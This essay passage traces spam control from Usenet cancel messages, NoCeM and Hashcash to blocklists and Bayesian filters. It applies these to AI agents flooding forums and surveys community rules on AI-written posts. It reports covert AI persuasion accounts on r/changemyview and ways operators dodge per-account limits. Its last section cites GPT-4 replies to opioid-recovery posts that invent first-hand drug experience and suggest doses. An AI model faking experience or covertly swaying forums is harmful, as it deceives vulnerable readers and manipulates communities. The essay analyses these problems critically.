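Removing spam also used almost as much of the network as the spam itself, because each removal required another message. CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) reports that on the day one administrator's system first handled a million messages, 40 percent were spam, 40 percent were cancel messages and 20 percent were legitimate. Those figures come from one server on a bad day, but Lewis estimated in 1998 that spam and cancel messages together made up as much as 80 percent of Usenet's text. The University of Toronto's *GPU Usenet spam reports*, which describe a server that did its own filtering, count incoming cancel messages as useless traffic.

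### NoCeM: advice that readers could ignore

Cancelmoose eventually wrote an alternative called NoCeM, pronounced "no see 'em". A volunteer publishes a list of messages they think aren't worth reading and signs it cryptographically so that others can verify who made it. Administrators and individual readers choose whose lists to follow and whether to delete the listed messages, mark them as read or ignore the advice. Skirvin points out that a reader could even use a list to find the messages and read them first.

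NoCeM removed the need for forgery. A bad list harmed only the people who had chosen it, and they could drop it at any time. But spam still travelled across the network, and NoCeM protected only those who set it up. In 1999 Skirvin said it was gaining support only slowly.

On 3 April 1998, after years that Lewis compared to trench warfare, he and his fellow volunteers went on strike and stopped sending cancel messages. In their statement in Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, they complained that more and more sites were refusing those messages while still counting on volunteers to catch spam before it arrived. They wanted internet providers to filter their own users' spam. A weakness of voluntary moderation on any forum is that when volunteers do it well, the people who benefit see little reason to help.

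### The Usenet Death Penalty

Volunteers could seldom act against a spammer directly, but they could put pressure on the company that connected the spammer to Usenet. Their last resort was the Usenet Death Penalty, in which administrators either refused every message from a provider or sent out cancel messages for all of them, including the legitimate ones. Skirvin describes the usual steps before the second, harsher option: warnings, a public discussion and, if people agreed, a week for the provider to fix the problem.

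The best-known target was UUNET, which called itself the world's largest internet provider. Tech Monitor reported that between a third and a half of all Usenet spam had recently come through it. Brian Moore, an administrator in Britain, told CNN that he had sent UUNET about 50 complaints in a week and received only form letters. On 1 August 1997, volunteers began canceling everything posted from UUNET's dial-up accounts.

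Four days later, UUNET (1997) issued a press release calling the volunteers misinformed and their actions illegal. It said that over 99 percent of its spam investigations involved companies that resold its service. UUNET also announced technology to trace the source of spam and a filter on newsgroup posts from senders it couldn't authenticate. Until a better system was ready, the filter kept individual dial-up customers from posting through UUNET's news servers at all.

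The volunteers lifted the penalty on 6 August, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam from UUNET. It's unclear how much of the decrease UUNET caused, because the volunteers' spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, also credited restraint by users, filtering at other sites and spammers moving to other providers (*Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution*, 1997). If spammers moved, some of the spam that had come from UUNET was now coming from other providers.

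The evidence is clearer that the threat itself changed how companies behaved. In February 1998, Netcom acted before a planned penalty took effect. Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998) quotes the company's marketing vice president, who said that many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet, "so we treated this threat very seriously".

Dave Hayes, who campaigned for free speech on Usenet, called the UUNET penalty the worst act of censorship the internet had seen. Bell (1998), in *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*, stressed that taking part was voluntary, since every administrator could ignore the penalty. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* notes that AOL and EarthLink didn't honour cancel messages, so their users would still see posts from a penalised company. But UUNET customers who had never sent spam still had their posts removed from most of the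 network, and the volunteers were counting on them to complain. A forum that blocks every account from one hosting company also cuts off innocent people, and it should at least know how many.

Opinions differ on whether this work saved Usenet. Templeton thinks that spam did a lot to ruin it but that volunteers brought newsgroup spam under control, while Netcraft's *spams tenth birthday today* says that spam "effectively destroyed the usefulness of newsgroups". They may be describing different stages of the same decline. Cancelbots kept many groups readable, but this took constant work, and people could go to the web instead. Templeton also describes damage that cancelbots could not repair. Spammers collected email addresses from newsgroup posts, so people stopped posting or hid their addresses, and it became harder to move a private argument out of the group.

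### Eternal September

Usenet also had a problem in those years that was unrelated to abuse. Every September, new university students got internet access and filled the newsgroups with beginners' questions. The regulars had learned to wait for them to pick up the local customs. According to NewsDemon's *The History of Usenet*, AOL opened Usenet to its subscribers in September 1993, and newcomers then kept arriving all year. This became known as "Eternal September". NewsDemon sells Usenet access, and its date for AOL may be off by some months.

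The Breidbart Index did not help with a large influx of newcomers. Someone who asks one naive question in one newsgroup has an index of 1, and if ten thousand people do the same, the result is ten thousand unrelated messages with an index of 1 each, so no one has broken a rule. But regulars can teach only so many people at a time, and if too many arrive at once, the newcomers learn how to behave mostly from each other. At least one subreddit, however, has absorbed a rush of newcomers with its norms intact.

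AI agents can be as numerous as a spammer's posts, while each looks like a separate newcomer. They are easier to deal with than the students who joined Usenet each September in that an agent can read all of a forum's rules before its first post. But Usenet regulars taught newcomers mainly by replying to them, and agents on Moltbook rarely returned to a discussion when someone challenged what they had written. Students had usually learned something within about a month of a sharp reply, whereas an agent may repeat a mistake until its operator changes its instructions.

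### When every message is different

The Breidbart Index had the advantage of working without knowing who had posted a message. Twenty-five copies from 25 accounts scored the same as 25 copies from one, because their shared text connected them.

A language model removes that connection. Suppose a company wants to promote a heat pump in 25 repair communities. Posting the same advertisement separately in each gives an index of 25, which is over the limit. But if the company has an agent write 25 answers, each fitted to a different homeowner's question, software that compares texts will find 25 unrelated messages, each with an index of 1.

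Skirvin and Lewis had partly foreseen this. Their guidelines counted messages as substantively identical if they advertised the same service, whatever the wording. By that standard, the heat pump campaign is still spam. But someone has to decide that all 25 answers advertise the same thing, which is the kind of judgement about content that the rule was meant to avoid. A language model could now make that judgement cheaply for thousands of posts, but it would also group the campaign's posts with those of honest owners who like the same heat pump.

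The messages in some campaigns don't even promote the same product. One team at the University of Zurich posted all of its comments on r/changemyview, but it was replying to people with many different opinions, so counting similar messages would have found few matches.

Usenet faced an early version of this problem when an anonymous programmer called HipCrime released software that destroyed posts by replacing them with long, randomly generated text. Volunteers generally stopped such attacks within a couple of days. Skirvin explains that most major attacks shared some pattern in their headers or text that a filter could recognise. Random text is also easy for a person to spot. An agent's posts may still share technical traces, but a reader who sees a sensible answer about a compressor has no reason to look for them.

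A forum can instead limit how much each account posts, regardless of content. The busiest agent on Moltbook averaged just over 300 posts and comments a day, and a daily limit of 20 would have cut that by more than 90 percent. But its operator could return to the old rate with 16 accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. The limit is still worth having because it restrains a badly configured agent whose operator isn't trying to evade it.

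Such a limit keeps the Usenet rule's best feature, that people who disagree about nearly everything else can check and accept it. A forum can apply the limit to everyone without first working out who is a person. It should set the number with its most active human members in mind, since the person who writes 30 answers a day on a repair forum may be the one who knows the most.

NoCeM's approach would also let communities keep their own standards. A fiction-writing group that rejects all AI-written text and a repair forum that tolerates it could follow different lists of accounts to hide. But most people never change a default setting, so whoever chooses the default list would still have a lot of power.

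Pressure on providers is harder to use against AI agents. UUNET could trace a spammer and cut off the connection, and it had paying customers to lose. Many agents also depend on a company that supplies the model or hosting and can close an account. But when an operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no model supplier to complain to, so a forum would need some way to hold the operator responsible.

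## Raising the cost of posting: what contained email spam

A limit on each account does little if an operator can open another account for free. Email had the same weakness from the start, because anyone could write to anyone for free. Engineers designed schemes to charge spammers for sending, but few people used them. Today, filtering combined with records of each sender's past behavior keeps most spam out of inboxes.

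### The spammer's sum

Sending spam pays as long as

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

For years, nobody outside the spam business knew how likely a spam email was to lead to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm passed its instructions through relays, so the researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in spam that Storm was already sending. Anyone who clicked on a changed link in a pharmacy advertisement landed on a copy of the pharmacy's website, which recorded the shopping cart and showed an error at checkout.

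Over 26 days, Storm directed 347,590,389 pharmacy emails through those relays. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The copied site got 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails sent. Their carts totaled $2,731.88.

That comes to $7.86 of revenue per million emails, or about $3.93 for the spammer if the pharmacy kept half, as such businesses usually did. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have cost more than the campaign took in. The going rate for hiring a spammer, just under $80 per million, was about twenty times the spammer's $3.93 share. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves, over a network that cost them little to run. The campaign could have brought in about $3.5 million a year if scaled up to all of Storm.

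Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and the researchers warned against applying the sales rate they measured to other spam. But a business that must send millions of messages to make one sale can't afford much per message.

### Computational postage

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, suggested that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email. Charging money instead would require a payment system, and friends would have to pay to write to each other. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve, but the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. It depended on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer couldn't reuse one answer for a million people. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents. Legitimate bulk senders could pay an authority for a shortcut to solving the puzzle, and the authority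 could pass the money on to the recipients.

The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed independently in 1997 and described more fully in *Hashcash* (2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a number and computes the hash, trying new numbers until the hash starts with k zeros. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so this takes about 2ᵏ attempts, or roughly a million if k is 20. The result serves as a stamp, which the recipient can check by computing one hash. The recipient keeps a list of used stamps so that nobody can reuse one.

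It is hard to decide how much computation each email should require. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about a dollar a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make a dollar a day in profit from it. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email and might do so again. At that rate, each computer would need to send only 2,000 emails a day. To limit it to that number, each puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

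But spammers could hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and a goal of reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate email. To meet that goal, each machine had to be limited to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle had to take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes, to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, which leaves some room under either limit, but some people send far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the puzzles would have stopped between 0.6 and 1.6 percent of them from sending their usual daily mail. Many people also turn on a computer, send a batch of messages and turn it off again, so the share of customers affected rises to between 5 and 13 percent when mail is counted by the hour.

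Laurie and Clayton used a response rate of 0.003 percent, taken from press reports, but Storm's was several hundred times lower. If Storm's owners had paid a dollar a day for each machine, a puzzle that took a third of a second to solve would have wiped out their profit without ordinary senders noticing it. But they paid nothing for the machines, so the argument about hijacked computers is much stronger than the one about prices. CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable.

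Back objected that a scheme could require proof of work only for first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might well change the calculations but would bring a lot of complications. By then, Back was using Hashcash to keep filters from discarding legitimate mail and didn't require it of anyone. A first-contact requirement is easier to apply on a forum, which can impose it once, when someone opens an account.

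### Shared blocklists

A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that have sent spam. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its address on the list and can refuse the message before reading it. Blocking lowers spammers' chances of a sale and forces them to keep finding new machines.

Lewis and Sergeant (2012) report in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* that the first such list for email appeared in 1997 and had a major effect on spammers who worked from fixed addresses. (Lewis is the volunteer who had cancelled so much spam on Usenet.) Spammers switched to other people's badly secured servers, and other volunteers started lists of those servers. By 2012 there were over 700 public lists. Kanich and colleagues found that, at most mail domains, fewer of a Storm machine's messages got through once the machine appeared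 on a major blocklist, although filters that had learned to recognise the messages may explain part of the drop.

Blocklists also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some operators list a whole range of addresses because a few sent spam, and Lewis and Sergeant note that a few operators have added "spite listings" of people who insulted them. Their guidelines allow even that if the operator discloses it, since each mail administrator chooses which lists to trust. But they advise administrators to avoid lists that charge for removal, as Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) reports.

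Many innocent people get blocked because they share an IP address with someone else. An internet provider may give one address to many customers at once, or pass it to a different customer every day. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) found such addresses on more than half of 151 public blocklists, which covered attacks and malware as well as spam. A single listing could affect at least 78 legitimate users. Some listings lasted 44 days, the full length of the longer of the two observation periods, and may have continued after it ended.

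Administrators often forget which lists they rely on. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), the owner of one blocklist complains about badly configured mail servers that kept sending him misdirected queries. He made his answers very slow, but nobody seemed to notice. His last resort was to answer that every address was on the list, which would make any server that relied on the list refuse all incoming mail.

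### Filters that learn from the mail

A spammer can change machines, but the message still has to contain something that sells. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, built a filter on that idea. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each pile. From the counts, it estimated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. For two words with probabilities a and b, Bayes' rule combines them like this:

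P(spam) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 97 percent probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" 99 percent, so his formula gave a message with both words a probability of 99.97 percent. The method worked even though the formula treats words as independent evidence, which they aren't, and assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. The filter used the fifteen most telling words in each message, including words such as "though" and "tonight" that counted in the message's favour.

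Graham reported that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. In that mail, a word like "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was almost enough to get a message through. *Better Bayesian Filtering* compares his results with those of a similar filter from 1998, which caught only 92 percent of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16 percent of legitimate mail. Most people would rather delete ten advertisements than lose one real message, so the rate of wrongly blocked mail was enough to make the older filter useless.

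Spammers responded by varying their wording. By 2008, Storm's software was filling in templates to make every email different. Graham had expected this and argued that it wouldn't be enough, because spam would have to look just like your mail to beat a filter trained on it. He thought this would severely limit what spammers could say, since most spam is a sales pitch, unlike most ordinary mail.

### Knowing who sent it

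Filters work better if they also know how a sender has behaved before. But for a long time, the sender's name on an email was whatever the sender had typed, just as it was on Usenet's forged cancel messages. Engineers fixed this with three standards that work together:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @, publish a list of the computers that may send its mail.
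- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the recipient's server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC ties these checks to the address that the reader sees. As the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* explains, the domain's owner can also state how recipients should handle mail that fails, and ask for reports.

The IETF, which develops internet standards, put DMARC on its formal standards track only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Large mail providers had already been using it for years.

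None of this shows that a message is honest or wanted. A spammer can buy a domain and sign every message correctly. But complaints then count against that domain, and a replacement costs money and starts without a good record. A legitimate sender can keep its reputation when it moves to a new server. Forum accounts build up a reputation too, but an operator can abandon an account and open a new one.

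### What did most

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these steps contributed, and they depend on each other. The best evidence comes from test accounts that Kanich and colleagues added to Storm's mailing lists. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 130. Hotmail refused to accept most of Storm's mail, while Gmail accepted a lot of it and then moved it to the spam folder, so both ways of filtering could work very well. Many small mail domains seemed to have no effective protection.

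Filtering by the large providers, which took the sender's reputation into account, probably did the most to contain spam. Authentication made those reputations more reliable, and blocklists cut off the easiest sources. Computational postage can't have contributed much, because so few people used it. Nakamoto, a site that teaches cryptocurrency programming, similarly explains that email moved to a few companies with enormous amounts of data, and that those companies no longer needed Hashcash.

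The drawback is that those companies decide whose mail gets read. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new spam campaign within minutes and has many examples to learn from. Someone who runs a small mail server has neither advantage, and if Gmail's software flags the server as suspicious, there may be nobody to appeal to. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to use all three authentication standards. The rule is sensible, but one company was able to impose it on much of the world. Small forums could similarly end up depending on a few companies that rate accounts.

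### What a forum can charge

Forums can require effort, time, favours or money from people who want to post. Suppose a repair forum tries each of the following measures separately, and an operator wants 1,000 accounts there. The amounts are only examples.

| Measure | Cost to the operator | Cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA at sign-up | A few dollars in total | A few seconds, or more for people with poor sight |
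| Limit of 20 posts a day | Nothing, up to 20,000 posts a day | Nothing, unless they answer a lot of questions |
| One-week wait before posting | One week for all 1,000 accounts together | One week with a broken heat pump |
| Minimum account age and karma | A month's planning and some harmless posts | Nothing with an old account, otherwise the same month and posts |
| Invitation from a member | One invitation, then more from its own accounts | Knowing someone on the forum |
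| $5 fee | $5,000, plus $5 to replace each banned account | $5 and a way to pay online |
| $5 refundable deposit | $5,000 tied up, and lost only on banned accounts | $5 for a while, and the risk of an unfair ban |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photos that contain traffic lights. It no longer separates the two, because image-recognition software could reliably pass Google's photo-grid version by 2024, and services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs have long charged only a few dollars per thousand. Some newer versions show no puzzle and instead score the visitor's browser and behaviour, which is a form of bot detection. CAPTCHAs can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Ramanathan and colleagues describe someone who had to solve them on every site protected by the web company Cloudflare because another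 person using the same IP address was sending spam.

Delays have a different flaw. A thousand accounts can wait at the same time, so an operator loses only one week however many it has. A homeowner whose heat pump fails in January also loses a week, and will probably ask somewhere else. Delays are good at stopping people who act on impulse, such as a banned member who comes straight back to continue an argument. They also give moderators time to notice a batch of accounts that signed up on the same afternoon.

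Karma requirements used to take effort to meet because a person had to write posts that other people liked. Agents can now write such posts, and the University of Zurich's AI accounts easily collected karma on r/changemyview.

An operator can easily get invitations if members can hand them out freely. If each account can invite five more, a single account can grow to over 1,000 in five rounds. Lobsters, a forum for programmers, deals with this by publishing who invited whom. When moderators find one bad account, they can check the others connected to it by invitations, and members have a reason to be careful about whom they invite. But the homeowner with the broken heat pump probably doesn't know any members who could invite them.

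Money is the only one of these costs that grows in step with the number of accounts. MetaFilter, a general discussion site, introduced a one-time $5 fee for new members in 2004. Proof of personhood, if it works, also puts a price on each extra account. What a fee adds to the cost of a post depends on how long the account survives:

cost per post = fee / number of posts before a ban

A $5 fee adds 50 cents to the cost of each post if moderators ban the account after ten posts, but only half a cent if the account lasts for 1,000. Fifty cents is more than 60,000 times what the average Storm email earned. So a fee deters operators only to the extent that the forum can find and remove their accounts. The same is true of a deposit, which honest members can get back, though a forum that needs money then has a reason to find fault with them.

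Digg charged for early access for several months, and the flood of automated accounts that its chief executive described appears to have come with the open launch. That is only a hint that fees work, since spammers also have little to gain from a site that few people can see. Fees also exclude people who can't spare $5, have no bank card or don't want a payment linked to what they write. On a repair forum, many people come with one question and might never pay to ask it. The forum could let them ask for free and charge only for answering or posting links, but it would then be charging its volunteers. Dwork and Naor's idea of passing the money to the recipients would suit a forum well, because the fees could pay the moderators who check the posts.

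### When the aim is influence

Storm's owners needed millions of emails to make one sale, so almost any price per email would have made their spam unprofitable. An agent that tries to change what people believe, or which product they trust, may need only a few posts. The Zurich accounts averaged about 45 comments each over four months, or roughly one every three days, so a limit of 20 posts a day would not have affected them.

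A fee would have made little difference either. With the generic prompt, about one AI reply in six won a delta. If each post cost 50 cents, each delta would have cost about $3, which many political campaigns would be happy to pay to change one person's mind. That figure is only as reliable as the experiment, and it doesn't count any effect on others who read the thread.

The calculation also changes for sellers. If a company makes $30 on each bottle of a sleep supplement, one sale pays for six $5 accounts. By contrast, Storm had to send nearly four million emails to take in $30. A chatbot that cites the thread could bring in more sales at no extra cost.

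Graham's argument about wording is also weaker for forums. Email filters could rely on spam containing a sales pitch and usually a link. A forum reply saying that a certain compressor lasted twelve years needs neither, and a language model can write it in the style of the forum's regular members. The text then contains little evidence of spam, so a forum's spam filter has to rely more on the account's history and its connections to other accounts.

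Some operators, such as governments and political groups, spend from a budget and don't need to make a profit, so a higher price only reduces how much they can buy. At $5 each, $10,000 still buys 2,000 accounts, enough to outnumber the regulars on most repair forums.

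## Community rules that forbid or restrict AI-written posts

A community can forbid AI-written posts outright instead of charging a fee, which an operator with a budget can pay. Thousands of communities have restricted AI-written posts since ChatGPT came out. Their rules differ most in how they treat people who use a model only to edit their own writing.

| Community | AI-written text | AI editing | Agents posting alone | Who enforces the rule |
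|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, as AI-written text | Volunteer moderators, within limits set by the company |
| Hacker News | Forbidden in comments | Forbidden in comments | Forbidden, as AI-written text | Paid moderators and users who flag comments |
| English Wikipedia | Forbidden in articles, except some translation | Allowed for small corrections to one's own text | Forbidden without approval | Volunteer editors |
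| LessWrong | Allowed in labelled blocks | Light editing allowed; heavy editing counts as AI-written | Forbidden unless a person vouches for the post, with one exception | Site moderators and an automatic detector |
| Atlassian's forums | Forbidden if the model supplied the substance | Allowed | No separate rule | Company moderators, after reports from members |

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

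In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it. People were pasting in thousands of answers that looked good but were often wrong, and only someone who knew the subject could tell. The moderators objected to the quality of the answers, but they banned all ChatGPT answers because they could then recognise its style much faster than they could check its code.

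At the end of May 2023, the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing posts and suspending users for suspected AI use in most cases. It argued that they were making too many mistakes and driving away people who had written their own answers. Moderators objected that they used more evidence than the company acknowledged, and that it had overruled them without consulting them. On 5 June, many moderators and other volunteers across Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, went on strike. Like the Usenet volunteers in 1998, they withdrew unpaid work that a company relied on. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what kinds of evidence moderators could act on.

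The ban is still in force. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, reports that it now covers AI-generated and AI-assisted content everywhere on the site except in users' profiles. The original reason for the ban has become weaker, because models answer programming questions far more accurately than they did in 2022. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that the ban reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers on Stack Exchange, though its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's release a few days earlier.

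### Hacker News and Wikipedia

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers, run by the startup investor Y Combinator. In March 2026 it added a rule against generated and AI-edited comments, on the grounds that the site is for conversation between people. The rule doesn't cover the articles that users link to. A few months later the user levkk, in *Ask HN*, proposed a way to mark linked articles as AI-generated. The site's moderator, dang, replied that many readers already discount such articles, and that he planned to let users give suspected AI writing as a reason for flagging a post. When someone asked whether that would make an AI-generated article a violation, he said he didn't know yet. He called enforcement of the existing rule on comments "a separate question".

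English Wikipedia restricted AI-written articles in two steps. Under a November 2025 guideline, language models shouldn't be used to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025), but editors could still use them to expand existing ones. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced the guideline with a rule against using models to generate or rewrite any article content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, writes that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the count as 40 to 2 in favor.

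Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues describe two exceptions to Wikipedia's AI ban in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, an article for Wikipedia's own newspaper. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. A separate rule keeps generative AI out of the pages where editors discuss articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

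The official reason for the guideline is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core policies, such as the requirement that readers can verify every claim. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was also thinking of agents. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles that month, and Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work nonstop and do more damage than any human editor, even one using a model.

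Wikipedia's editors banned AI writing even though people don't read an encyclopedia for the writer's personal experience. Their main reason was that someone has to open each cited source and check whether it supports the sentence, which takes just as long when the sentence took almost no time to write.

David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the guideline should be stricter. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that Spanish Wikipedia already bans AI-written articles without the same allowances for editing and translation. It adds that some AI text will probably go undetected, especially on pages that few editors watch.

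### LessWrong's argument from testimony

In 2025 LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, told established members to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, leave out anything they couldn't verify, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on everyone else.

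*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* introduced a new policy in early 2026. Text counts as AI output if a model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if a model substantially revised what a person wrote. Authors must put such text in a block that names the model. They may use a model for light editing and research. A footnote on what counts as "substantially" reads, "We'll know it when we see it." One moderator drew the line somewhere between correcting scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The site's software now rejects posts from both new and established members if they score too high on an AI detector.

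The moderators argue that a post is a kind of testimony about what its author believes and how strongly. Suppose a reader asks why the author is so sure of a claim, and the author answers that a model wrote the sentence and that, on rereading it, they aren't so sure. The post gave the reader a false impression of what the author thinks, even if the claim is true. AI editing can have the same effect, because a model may swap a word or add a qualifier that changes the meaning without the author noticing. The argument would apply equally to posts written by a human ghostwriter, so it doesn't depend on models being unreliable or mindless.

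Agents may post on LessWrong only together with a person who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it, and that person's existing account must be the main author. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* makes one exception, which is in effect for AI whistleblowers. An agent may post alone, even if someone wants the information kept secret, if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. An agent that isn't sure whether it qualifies can ask a moderator.

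### Judging quality instead

Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, runs forums where customers help each other. In June 2026, its *Using AI on the forums* told members to "focus on quality, not on tools". Members may use a model to format, translate or polish an answer, but the core of the answer should be their own, and they are responsible for its accuracy. Atlassian also told them not to report a post just because it sounds like AI. The company dropped an earlier request to disclose wholly AI-generated answers because it had decided people shouldn't post them at all.

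Even this rule depends partly on where the ideas came from. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggests a version for LessWrong and similar communities that depends less on origin. A person must improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what a model wrote. This version still requires some human work, but a moderator could enforce most of it by asking whether the result is worth reading.

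A big practical advantage of a quality rule is that moderators don't have to prove who or what wrote a post. They do have to judge whether the post is any good, and on a repair forum that may take an expert.

### Rules on Reddit

Reddit lets each community decide whether to forbid or restrict AI-written posts. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of over 300,000 English-language subreddits in November 2024 and compared about 228,000 of them with a collection from July 2023. They used a language model to identify the rules about AI, after adjusting its instructions until its results closely matched those of human coders.

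| | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All subreddits with an AI rule | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1 percent of subreddits with an AI rule | 8.4% | 17.1% |

The overall figure is low partly because two thirds of the subreddits had no published rules at all. More than half of the AI rules were outright bans, and 18 percent asked for disclosure. The most common reasons were low quality, inauthenticity and low effort, each of which appeared in 11 to 13 percent of the AI rules. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned inaccuracy.

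Some 57 percent of the rules dealt with images or art, 7 percent mentioned text and 3 percent mentioned bots, so most weren't about forum answers. The counts are two years old, and the share has probably grown as agents have spread. A community without a rule may still care about the issue. Lloyd and colleagues point out that communities tend to write rules after something has gone wrong, and suggest that members of small, close-knit groups may agree without needing one.

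Some communities have adopted unexpected rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes one art subreddit that forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI, and another that accepts only AI images. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots, requires posts outside certain threads to be at least 95 percent human-written. It's hard to see how anyone could measure that, but even people who are fond of chatbots apparently want to hear from each other on a forum.

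### Should a comment's origin matter?

One argument for judging posts only by their content is that bans on AI writing can remove useful answers. If a reply correctly identifies the crankcase heater as the reason a homeowner's heat pump keeps tripping the breaker, deleting it because a model wrote it leaves the homeowner worse off. Current models probably give better answers about heat pumps than most of the people who would otherwise reply. In levkk's discussion, one commenter compared dismissing a text because of its author to an ad hominem attack.

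Bans also do the most harm to people who know the subject but struggle to write about it. A technician who has repaired heat pumps in Poland for twenty years may have the best answer on the forum but write poor English. Someone with dyslexia may need help with every sentence, and someone who can't type for long may dictate and have software tidy up the transcript. One LessWrong member, who described their brain as "just kind of weird", relies on Claude to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose. They said that in one discussion, their comment written with Claude's help got 13 upvotes and the one they wrote alone got 1. Two comments can't show a general effect, but it's easy to see why this person would dread a ban on AI editing.

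Enforcement can hurt people who don't use AI but whose writing resembles its output. A technical writer on Atlassian's forum pointed out that models learned their tidy, structured style from people like him.

Supporters of bans can answer some of these objections by allowing exceptions. A later version of *New LessWrong Editor!* advises people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, which usually doesn't trigger the site's detectors. That would suit the Polish technician, but it does little for someone who needs a model to organise their thoughts, because the policy restricts heavy rewriting. One moderator offered to look at heavily edited posts in advance and waive the label if the author stood behind every word. An author might request this review for a long essay but is unlikely to do so for a three-line comment.

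People may also misjudge what a model has done to their writing. One LessWrong member was two-thirds of the way through a long series, dictating it and having Claude clean up the transcripts. They at first objected to the new policy because the results seemed no worse than their normal writing. They later called the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and rewrote everything by hand. They blamed their dictation more than Claude, but for a long time they hadn't noticed the problem because the text was polished.

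The best argument for caring whether a person or a model wrote a post is that anyone who wants a model's answer can get one in seconds without visiting a forum. People post questions on a forum because they want to hear from someone who has owned the same heat pump or gone through opioid withdrawal, and a model can only imitate an account of that experience.

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, show how AI-written replies can go wrong in health communities. They had GPT-4 reply to 17,341 posts, all written before ChatGPT existed, from five subreddits about recovering from opioid use. They listed the communities' norms using published rules, earlier research and comments that members rated highly. A second model judged whether each reply followed each norm, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

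| What the replies did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Avoided asking for or sharing personal details | 94% |
| Acknowledged the person's struggles or achievements | 75% |
| Gave prescriptive advice, such as specific doses | 35% |
| Claimed first-hand experience | 30% |
| Cited a source | 5% |

Members of these communities value first-hand experience, so a reply that offers it follows the norm. GPT-4 had never taken any drugs, but in one reply it claimed to have quit Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction, and in another it described its own starting dose and recommended a lower one. A moderator judging these replies by their content might well have rated them highly because of the invented experience.

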